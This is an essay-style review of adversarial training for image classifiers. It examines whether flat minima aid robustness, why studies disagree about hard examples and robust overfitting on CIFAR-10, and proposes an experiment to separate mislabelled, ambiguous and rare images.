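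Adversarial training may make the loss smoother in the input but sharper in the weights. When the perturbation budget ε is small, the loss under attack is roughly the ordinary loss plus ε times the size of the input gradient, so adversarial training pushes that gradient down. *How Learning Dynamics Drive Adversarially Robust Generalization?* argues that the same training raises the top eigenvalues of the weight Hessian. Robust features occupy relatively few directions, so the gradients from different images become more alike and their contributions to the curvature concentrate in those directions. This step relies on general observations about robust features and is less certain than the algebra. If the argument is right, flatness in the weights is a poor guide to how smoothly the outputs change with the input.

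### Drawings of the decision boundary

A mislabelled photograph illustrates the argument about the boundary. Suppose a cat labelled "dog" lies among correctly labelled cats. Ordinary training can fit it by bending the boundary around a single point. Adversarial training at 8/255 has to put a box around that point on the "dog" side, extending 8/255 in either direction for each of the photograph's 3,072 colour values. The boundary must bulge around this box, so nearby cats lose some of their margin. Leaving the photograph out removes the bulge, and training on it with a weaker attack makes the bulge smaller.

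It is plausible that outliers bend the decision boundary, but the evidence is mostly drawings. Mądry and colleagues sketched boxes around data points, and Sitawarin and colleagues drew attack paths that stop near a curved line. Li and Spratling went further and measured how far an attack must move each image to change its class, but they measured only one direction per image, which doesn't show whether outliers bend the boundary. A better test would be to train networks with and without a set of outliers, then measure the distance from neighbouring images to the boundary in many directions.

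Even clear evidence that the models are smoother would not settle whether smoothness makes them more robust. Linear classifiers have flat decision boundaries, the simplest possible, yet Goodfellow and colleagues used them to explain why adversarial examples exist.

### Does a flatter minimum make a network more robust?

The usual argument for flat minima is that the loss surface for new images is a slightly shifted version of the one for training images. If it shifts by 0.1 in the steepest direction, the loss on new images rises by 0.25 in the sharp example above and by 0.025 in the flat one.

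Adversarial weight perturbation tests this idea by making flatness part of the training objective. After generating the attacked images, it searches for the small change to the weights that most increases the loss on those images. It then updates the original weights using the gradient computed at the altered ones. *Conserve-Update-Revise to Cure Generalization and Robustness Trade-off in Adversarial Training* (2024) lists the method among the remedies for robust overfitting and credits it with improving robustness.

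The gain was 0.6 points under AutoAttack in Li and Spratling's comparison, while Lee and colleagues' figures suggest almost four points under A³, if their two baselines differ only in the weight perturbation. These results are better evidence that flatness helps than a correlation would be, because the method changes flatness deliberately. But the method also makes it harder for the network to fit the training images closely, so the gain could come from less memorisation, with flatness as a by-product.

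Sitawarin and colleagues also cite weight averaging, which replaces the final weights with an average from many points in training, as a method that finds flatter regions. Here too, flatness is only one possible explanation, since averaging also removes some of the noise from individual updates. Wu, Wang and Chen used an averaged network as a teacher, so their results combine the effects of averaging and soft labels. Averaging weights from separate runs would be riskier in adversarial training than in ordinary training, because Liu and colleagues found that the minima from different runs are less well connected, with regions of higher loss between them.

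Sitawarin and colleagues' own results on a small ResNet count against a simple link between smoothness and robustness. The table gives their CIFAR-10 figures at a perturbation size of 8/255, including the gap in percentage points between robust accuracy on training and test images.

| Training | Curvature late in training | Gap | Robust accuracy (AutoAttack) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Highest | 2.42 | 45.19% |
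| Smooth, curvature | Middle | 2.08 | 44.88% |
| Smooth, probability gap | Lowest | 2.33 | 44.54% |

The flattest network was the least robust. The differences are small enough to be noise, but there is no sign that flatness helped. Sitawarin and colleagues say that the gaps follow the same order as the curvature, but the network with the middle curvature has the smallest gap. In slides for the paper, they call their improvement on CIFAR "minor but consistent", but on this network only clean accuracy improved.

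Liu and colleagues' eigenvalue measurements support the same conclusion. The network trained without attacks had the lowest curvature, and networks trained this way have almost no robustness to attacks. This comparison is less direct because the team measured each network's curvature on the loss that network was trained to minimise.

Raw curvature is also an uncertain guide to robustness because it can differ between networks that compute the same function and are therefore equally robust. Liu and colleagues credit this point to Dinh and colleagues' 2017 work. For example, suppose a network with two weights outputs a · b for the input 1, and the loss is (ab − 1)². With a = b = 1, the loss is zero and the largest Hessian eigenvalue is 4. With a = 10 and b = 0.1, the network computes the same function, but the eigenvalue is about 200, or fifty times as large. ReLU networks allow the same rescaling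 between layers.

### Curricula in flat regions

*Flatness-aware Curriculum Learning via Adversarial Difficulty* (Aizawa and Hayashi, 2025) combined curricula with sharpness-aware minimisation, which perturbs the weights much as adversarial weight perturbation does but trains on unaltered images. Aizawa and Hayashi found that as training reaches a flat region, the loss and the input gradient become small for nearly every image, so a curriculum that ranks images by either one can no longer tell easy images from hard ones. On CIFAR-10 this happened from about epoch 125 of 200. The effect was strongest with sharpness-aware minimisation but also appeared with ordinary training.

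Their replacement score measures how much a one-step FGSM attack changes the loss, relative to the loss before the attack:

difficulty = |attacked loss − clean loss| / (clean loss + a small constant)

Training starts with low-scoring images and raises the score threshold over time. The table gives results for ResNet-18 models on CIFAR-100, all trained with sharpness-aware minimisation. Both curricula use the new score, but the symmetric one follows a different schedule. The last column shows accuracy on images with noise, blur and similar damage.

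| Curriculum | Largest eigenvalue | Clean accuracy | Damaged images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.47 | 78.99% | 49.91% |
| Self-paced | 7.49 | 78.89% | 50.06% |
| Symmetric self-paced | 19.92 | 79.89% | 50.95% |

The sharpest network did best on both tests, and the flattest did about as well as the one trained without a curriculum. So a flatter network isn't necessarily more accurate, even when the optimiser is designed to find flat regions. Aizawa and Hayashi don't report accuracy under attack, so we can't judge adversarial robustness directly from the table.

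Loss-based scores may stay useful for longer in adversarial training, because networks often still misclassify attacked training images at the end of training. Liu, Huang and colleagues also reduce the problem by averaging scores over epochs, including the early ones, when losses still differ widely. They found that training length hardly affected the ranking.

The new score has its own weakness because it divides by the clean loss. If an attack raises the loss on a well-learned image from 0.01 to 0.05, the difficulty is about 4. If it raises the loss on a mislabelled image from 2 to 5, the difficulty is 1.5. A curriculum based on this score would treat the mislabelled image as easier and introduce it first.

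## Why experiments on hard examples disagree

Which images count as hard depends on how researchers score difficulty, and this may explain the most direct contradiction in the literature. Both Lee and colleagues and Liu, Huang and colleagues blame robust overfitting on hard images. But Yu, Han and colleagues (2022) found in *Understanding Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training and Beyond* that their network overfitted as before when they removed the images with the highest losses, and stopped overfitting when they removed those with the lowest.

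### Removing images by their current loss

Yu and colleagues trained ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 with perturbation budgets from 0 to 10/255. Robust accuracy fell late in training only at large budgets, where the attacked training images had a mixture of low and high losses. At small budgets, most had a low loss. The high-loss images might cause this overfitting, since weak attacks produce few of them, or the low-loss images might, because a strong attack should have made them harder.

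The team then fixed the perturbation budget at 8/255 and removed images in various ranges of loss. They removed low-loss images from the start, but to keep training stable, they removed high-loss images only from about epoch 100, shortly before overfitting normally begins. Only removing low-loss images prevented the fall in robust accuracy. They got the same result on CIFAR-100 and SVHN, with a larger network, and with a limit on the perturbation's L2 norm (its straight-line length).

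A further experiment separated images whose loss was already low before epoch 100, when the learning rate dropped, from those whose loss became low afterwards. The second group caused most of the damage. Yu and colleagues suggest that an attack of fixed strength has less effect as the network becomes more robust, and that the attacked images that have become too easy lead to overfitting. This doesn't explain why easy images would do harm rather than have no effect.

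### A minimum loss for every image

Their remedy, minimum loss constrained adversarial training, keeps every image but changes how the network trains on those with a loss below a threshold, which is 1.5 for CIFAR-10. One version multiplies each low loss by the factor needed to raise it to the threshold. The other shifts the network's weights in the direction that most increases the total loss on the low-loss images, then computes the update at the shifted weights. The table gives robust accuracies for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

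| Training | 20-step PGD, best | 20-step PGD, final | AutoAttack, best | AutoAttack, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 52.29% | 44.43% | 47.99% | 42.08% |
| Loss scaling | 56.90% | 56.87% | 28.12% | 26.93% |
| Weight perturbation | 58.48% | 57.65% | 50.70% | 50.32% |

Networks trained with loss scaling appear highly robust under PGD but fail under AutoAttack. Yu and colleagues attribute this to a known weakness against attacks that rescale the scores, and say they designed this version only to test the cause of overfitting. The formula suggests that the weakness arises because training keeps pushing up scores that are already high, which can mask gradients in the same way as a high training temperature. For example, if the network gives the true class 95%, the loss is 0.05 and the method multiplies it by 29. The size of the gradient with respect to the true class's score rises from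 0.05 to 1.46, whereas without scaling it can never exceed 1, however wrong the network is. A flat PGD curve from such a network is therefore poor evidence about what causes overfitting.

Most of the gain from weight perturbation doesn't depend on singling out low-loss images. Ordinary adversarial weight perturbation, which uses every image, reached 49.94% accuracy under AutoAttack at its best checkpoint and 49.69% at its last. Concentrating on the low-loss images added less than a percentage point.

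The "low-loss" images also include many that the network still gets wrong under attack. At the threshold loss of 1.5, the network gives the true class a probability of only 22%. On CIFAR-100 the threshold is 4, which corresponds to a probability of 1.8%, compared with 1% for guessing evenly among the classes.

### Can both results be right?

The most promising explanation for the disagreement is that the teams measure difficulty at different times. Lee and colleagues count mistakes over many epochs, while Yu and colleagues use the current loss. For example, a photograph of an unusual cat might have a loss under attack that stays near 3 until epoch 100, then drops to 0.5 by epoch 150 as the network memorises it. Lee and colleagues would rank it among the hardest images in the dataset, but Yu and colleagues would treat it as a low-loss image once the network had memorised it. Liu, Huang and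 colleagues found that late in training, the loss falls fastest on the hardest images. So the images that Yu and colleagues blame most, those whose loss became low after epoch 100, may include many that the other teams call hard. Recording both measures in a single training run could test this.

If the two groups do overlap, removing low-loss images works by interrupting memorisation. Yu and colleagues describe removal as a special case of an algorithm that works on one batch at a time. The algorithm leaves an image out of the current update if its loss is below a cutoff, and includes it again when its loss rises above that cutoff. The network can therefore learn from the unusual cat without predicting its label with near certainty, as it would with a softened label. With a high enough cutoff, this would prevent overfitting almost by definition, because the network never fits any training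 image closely. The experiment would then be weak evidence about which images are harmful.

The other half of the result is harder to explain. The hardest images should have had high losses at epoch 100, so removing them should have helped if they were causing the overfitting. Perhaps the cutoff spared moderately hard images, which the network then memorised. Lee and colleagues also found that leaving out the hardest images reduced overfitting but did not eliminate it. The loss at one point in training is also a noisier measure of difficulty than a count over 90 epochs.

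The teams also measured different outcomes. Yu and colleagues tested whether robust accuracy still fell after its peak, while the main pruning experiment by Lee and colleagues measured how high the peak was. Removing hard images could raise the peak by a point and still leave a fall of several points afterwards, and preventing the fall doesn't guarantee a higher peak. Yu and colleagues advise against simply removing low-loss images, because the network then has less data to learn from.

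The budget doesn't explain the disagreement, since both teams used 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and both found worse overfitting at larger budgets. The attack used for scoring doesn't seem decisive either. Lee and colleagues used four difficulty scores to soften labels in PGD training, including one that other researchers computed from networks trained without attacks. All four raised robust accuracy under A³, from 51.80% to between 52.73% and 54.03%.

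One result contradicts Yu and colleagues more directly. *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2021) combined PGD training on CIFAR-10 with co-teaching, which Han and colleagues proposed in 2018 for data with wrong labels. Co-teaching trains two networks that each choose low-loss images for the other to learn from. With high-loss images filtered out this way, there was much less overfitting. Robust accuracy under AutoAttack fell by 1.1 points from the best checkpoint to the last, compared with 5.9 points for PGD training alone. Using two networks may also have helped, so this doesn't prove that the filtering was responsible, but it does make it difficult to treat low-loss images as the general cause of overfitting.

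### What networks do with random labels

Dong and colleagues also tested memorisation by giving every CIFAR-10 training image a random label, so that a model could fit the labels only by memorising them. They trained a WideResNet at 8/255. PGD training failed to fit the labels, even with larger networks, other optimisers and a weaker attack, but TRADES fitted them almost perfectly. Without data augmentation or other regularisation, TRADES reached a robust accuracy under 10-step PGD of 99.55% on the training images and 0.15% on test images.

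The network therefore had enough capacity, so PGD training failed for another reason. Dong and colleagues point to gradients that change abruptly when the weights move slightly, a problem much like the one Liu and colleagues described in their work on growing budgets. In TRADES, the loss on unaltered images dominates at first, so the network memorises those images before it fits the attacked copies. PGD training could also fit random labels when the team started with the loss on unaltered images and gradually shifted to the loss on attacked ones.

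That schedule is an easy-to-hard curriculum, and it helped a network memorise nonsense. Starting with an easier task may therefore keep a run from stalling, but it does not prevent memorisation.

The finding also weakens an argument against hard images. Lee and colleagues took the failure of PGD training on only the hardest 10,000 images as evidence that hard images contain no robust features. But PGD training can fail on data that another method fits easily, so the optimisation may have caused the failure. Rerunning the experiment with TRADES or a gradual start would help distinguish these explanations. If the network fitted the hard images and still did badly on test images, that would be much stronger evidence against them.

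### Are the labels wrong?

Separately trained networks largely agree on which training images are hard. Dong and colleagues ranked images by their loss under attack and compared the rankings using Kendall's rank coefficient. This is the share of image pairs that two networks put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It was 0.85 for two networks that differed only in their random seed. For a WideResNet and a ResNet-18 it was 0.78, which means they agreed on about 89% of pairs.

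The images with the highest losses were difficult to recognise, and Dong and colleagues say that some may have wrong labels. But their explanation for robust overfitting doesn't depend on wrong labels. They argue that assigning 100% probability to the correct class can be unsuitable, because some images naturally lie near the decision boundary and the label for a perturbed copy should be less confident. A larger perturbation budget makes this problem worse, which would explain why overfitting increases with the budget. Yu and colleagues explain the same pattern differently, so we can't use it to decide which explanation is right.

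Dong and colleagues' remedy is to keep a running average of the network's predictions for each image and penalise the network when its predictions on attacked copies stray from that average. On a ResNet-18, this raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 47.74% to 50.59% at the best checkpoint and from 41.84% to 49.62% at the last.

The right treatment depends on why an image is hard. If someone labelled a dog "cat", a network can learn the label only by learning something false. Removing the image or correcting its label should help, and giving the image extra weight should do harm. *Soften to Defend* (2024) shows examples of such errors in CIFAR-10. In its experiments, wrong labels in the training data caused overfitting, whereas random pixels and Gaussian noise did not, even at extreme strengths.

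Correcting the label can't fix an ambiguous image, such as a blurred animal that some people might call a cat and others a dog, because no single answer is clearly right. Soft labels suit these images better. They also suit a recognisable image close to the boundary between two classes, because its label fits the original photograph better than the attacked copy.

Other hard examples are rare but valid images, such as an aeroplane photographed from an unusual angle. People can easily recognise the aeroplane, but the training set has few similar images. The case for training on hard examples is strongest here, because removing the image also removes some of the little the network could learn about others like it. However, if there are too few such images to reveal a general pattern, the network may still memorise each one separately.

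Probably only a minority of the hard images are mislabelled. All of the hardest 5,000 could be mislabelled only if at least a tenth of the CIFAR-10 training labels were wrong. The random-label experiment by Lee and colleagues also suggests that most of the labels on these images carry information. With PGD training, final clean accuracy was 86.82% with the original labels on the hardest 5,000 images, 85.99% without those images and 82.31% with random labels on them. Keeping the original labels therefore gave slightly higher clean accuracy than leaving the images out, whereas it should have lowered accuracy if most of those labels had been wrong. The experiment doesn't show how many of the other hard images are ambiguous and how many are merely rare.

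### Images that matter for accuracy and images that matter for robustness

Ge, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Advancing Example Exploitation Can Alleviate Critical Challenges in Adversarial Training*, looked for a way through the disagreement by changing two parts of the loss separately. They score each image by a running average of the probability that the network gives its true class under attack:

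cₜ = α · cₜ₋₁ + (1 − α) · q_y

Here t is the epoch and α sets how slowly the average changes. They call the 30% of images with the lowest scores accuracy-crucial and the 30% with the highest scores robustness-crucial. In the terms used here, these are the hard and the easy images. They then trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with the TRADES loss:

λ_acc · (loss on the unaltered image) + λ_rob · KL(p‖q)

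The second term is the consistency penalty, and the usual weights were 1 and 6. At epoch 50 of 100, when the learning rate first dropped, the team changed one weight for one group and kept everything else the same.

| Change | Group | Effect on test images |
|---|---|---|
| λ_acc from 1 to 1.5 | Hard | Higher clean accuracy, severe robust overfitting |
| λ_acc from 1 to 0.5 | Hard | Less robust overfitting, much lower clean accuracy |
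| λ_acc from 1 to 1.5 or 0.5 | Easy | Little change |
| λ_rob from 6 to 4 | Hard | Better exchange of robustness for clean accuracy than in the easy group |
| λ_rob from 6 to 18 | Easy | Better exchange of clean accuracy for robustness than in the hard group |

The first two rows are the clearest evidence here that learning the labels of hard images late in training causes robust overfitting. They also show that clean accuracy depends on those labels, which is why people might want to train on them anyway. The last two rows are less conclusive because the team varied λ_rob much more for the easy images than for the hard ones.

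Ge and colleagues conclude that training should put less weight on robustness for hard images and more for easy ones. In their version of TRADES, λ_rob, the weight on the consistency term, rises steadily from the hardest image to the easiest. Raising its maximum from 10 to 20 further reduced the late fall in accuracy under 20-step PGD. This seems to conflict with the finding that low-loss images cause overfitting, but the two results may be compatible because the consistency term doesn't reward greater certainty about a label. The danger Yu and colleagues identified may come from fitting labels ever more closely, in which case it needn't apply to every way of training on easy images.

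Li and Spratling also used a consistency penalty, but they gave the most weight to vulnerable images, while Ge and colleagues gave the least to hard ones. Vulnerable and hard images differ somewhat, because a mislabelled image can have a high loss both before and after an attack, which makes it hard but not especially vulnerable.

### Who bears the cost of leaving images out

Leaving out hard images can raise average robustness while making the model worse for some users. Lee and colleagues measured 0% accuracy under attack on the hardest 5,000 images for a network trained without them, whereas a network trained without the 5,000 easiest images still classified many of those correctly. But the 0% is a poor measure of the harm from leaving out hard images, because the team had chosen images that networks keep getting wrong.

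Test images give a better idea of how much accuracy a model could lose if hard examples are left out of training. Across seven forms of adversarial training, Ge and colleagues found robust accuracy of about 15% on the hardest 30% of test images, compared with roughly 80% on the easiest 30%. Clean accuracy on the hard group ranged from about 45% to nearly 70%. Selection affects the robust figures too, because the ranking uses predictions under attack. Still, models have little robust accuracy to lose on hard images, so the main risk of leaving similar images out of training is lower clean accuracy.

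The pruning results fit this, since removing the hardest 10,000 training images lowered clean accuracy by more than it raised robust accuracy. If the new errors fall mostly on unusual images, people with unusual inputs will get more errors in everyday use, while the added protection will mostly benefit others.

Removing hard examples can also hurt whole classes. Suppose the 10,000 hardest images are removed, including 2,000 of cats and 300 of cars. Each class has 5,000 training images, so cats lose 40% of theirs and cars lose 6%. Removing the same share of each class would avoid this, but Lee and colleagues gained almost nothing from doing so with TRADES. Softening labels seems fairer, since it helped the hardest classes most in PGD training.

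### An experiment that could decide the matter

None of these experiments separates the different kinds of hard image. A more decisive test would do so before training:

1. Rank the CIFAR-10 training images by their average loss under PGD, using several networks that play no further part in the experiment.
2. Ask a group of people to label the hardest 10,000 without seeing the original labels. Count an image as mislabelled if most people agree on another class, ambiguous if they disagree, and rare but valid if they agree with the original label.
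3. Train networks that leave out equal numbers of each kind, with the same number of images from each class, and compare them with networks that leave out random images.
4. Train other networks on all the images with corrected labels for the mislabelled ones, and with labels for the ambiguous ones that match the split in people's answers.
5. Give every network the same number of updates and several random seeds. Report clean accuracy and AutoAttack results at the best and last checkpoints, for each class and for each kind of test image.

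If correcting the labels helped as much as removing the mislabelled images, the problem would be bad data, and the result would be little evidence against difficulty itself. If removing rare but valid images also raised the best robust accuracy, the case for leaving out hard examples would be far stronger than it is now. If removing them only reduced the fall in robust accuracy late in training, early stopping might have the same effect without discarding anything.

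The same runs could test Yu and colleagues' result. Some networks would skip images with low current loss, others would skip the same number at random, and the team would record which kinds of image each network skipped. If the images skipped after epoch 100 were mostly ones with a long record of being misclassified, the two sides would have been describing the same images at different stages of training.
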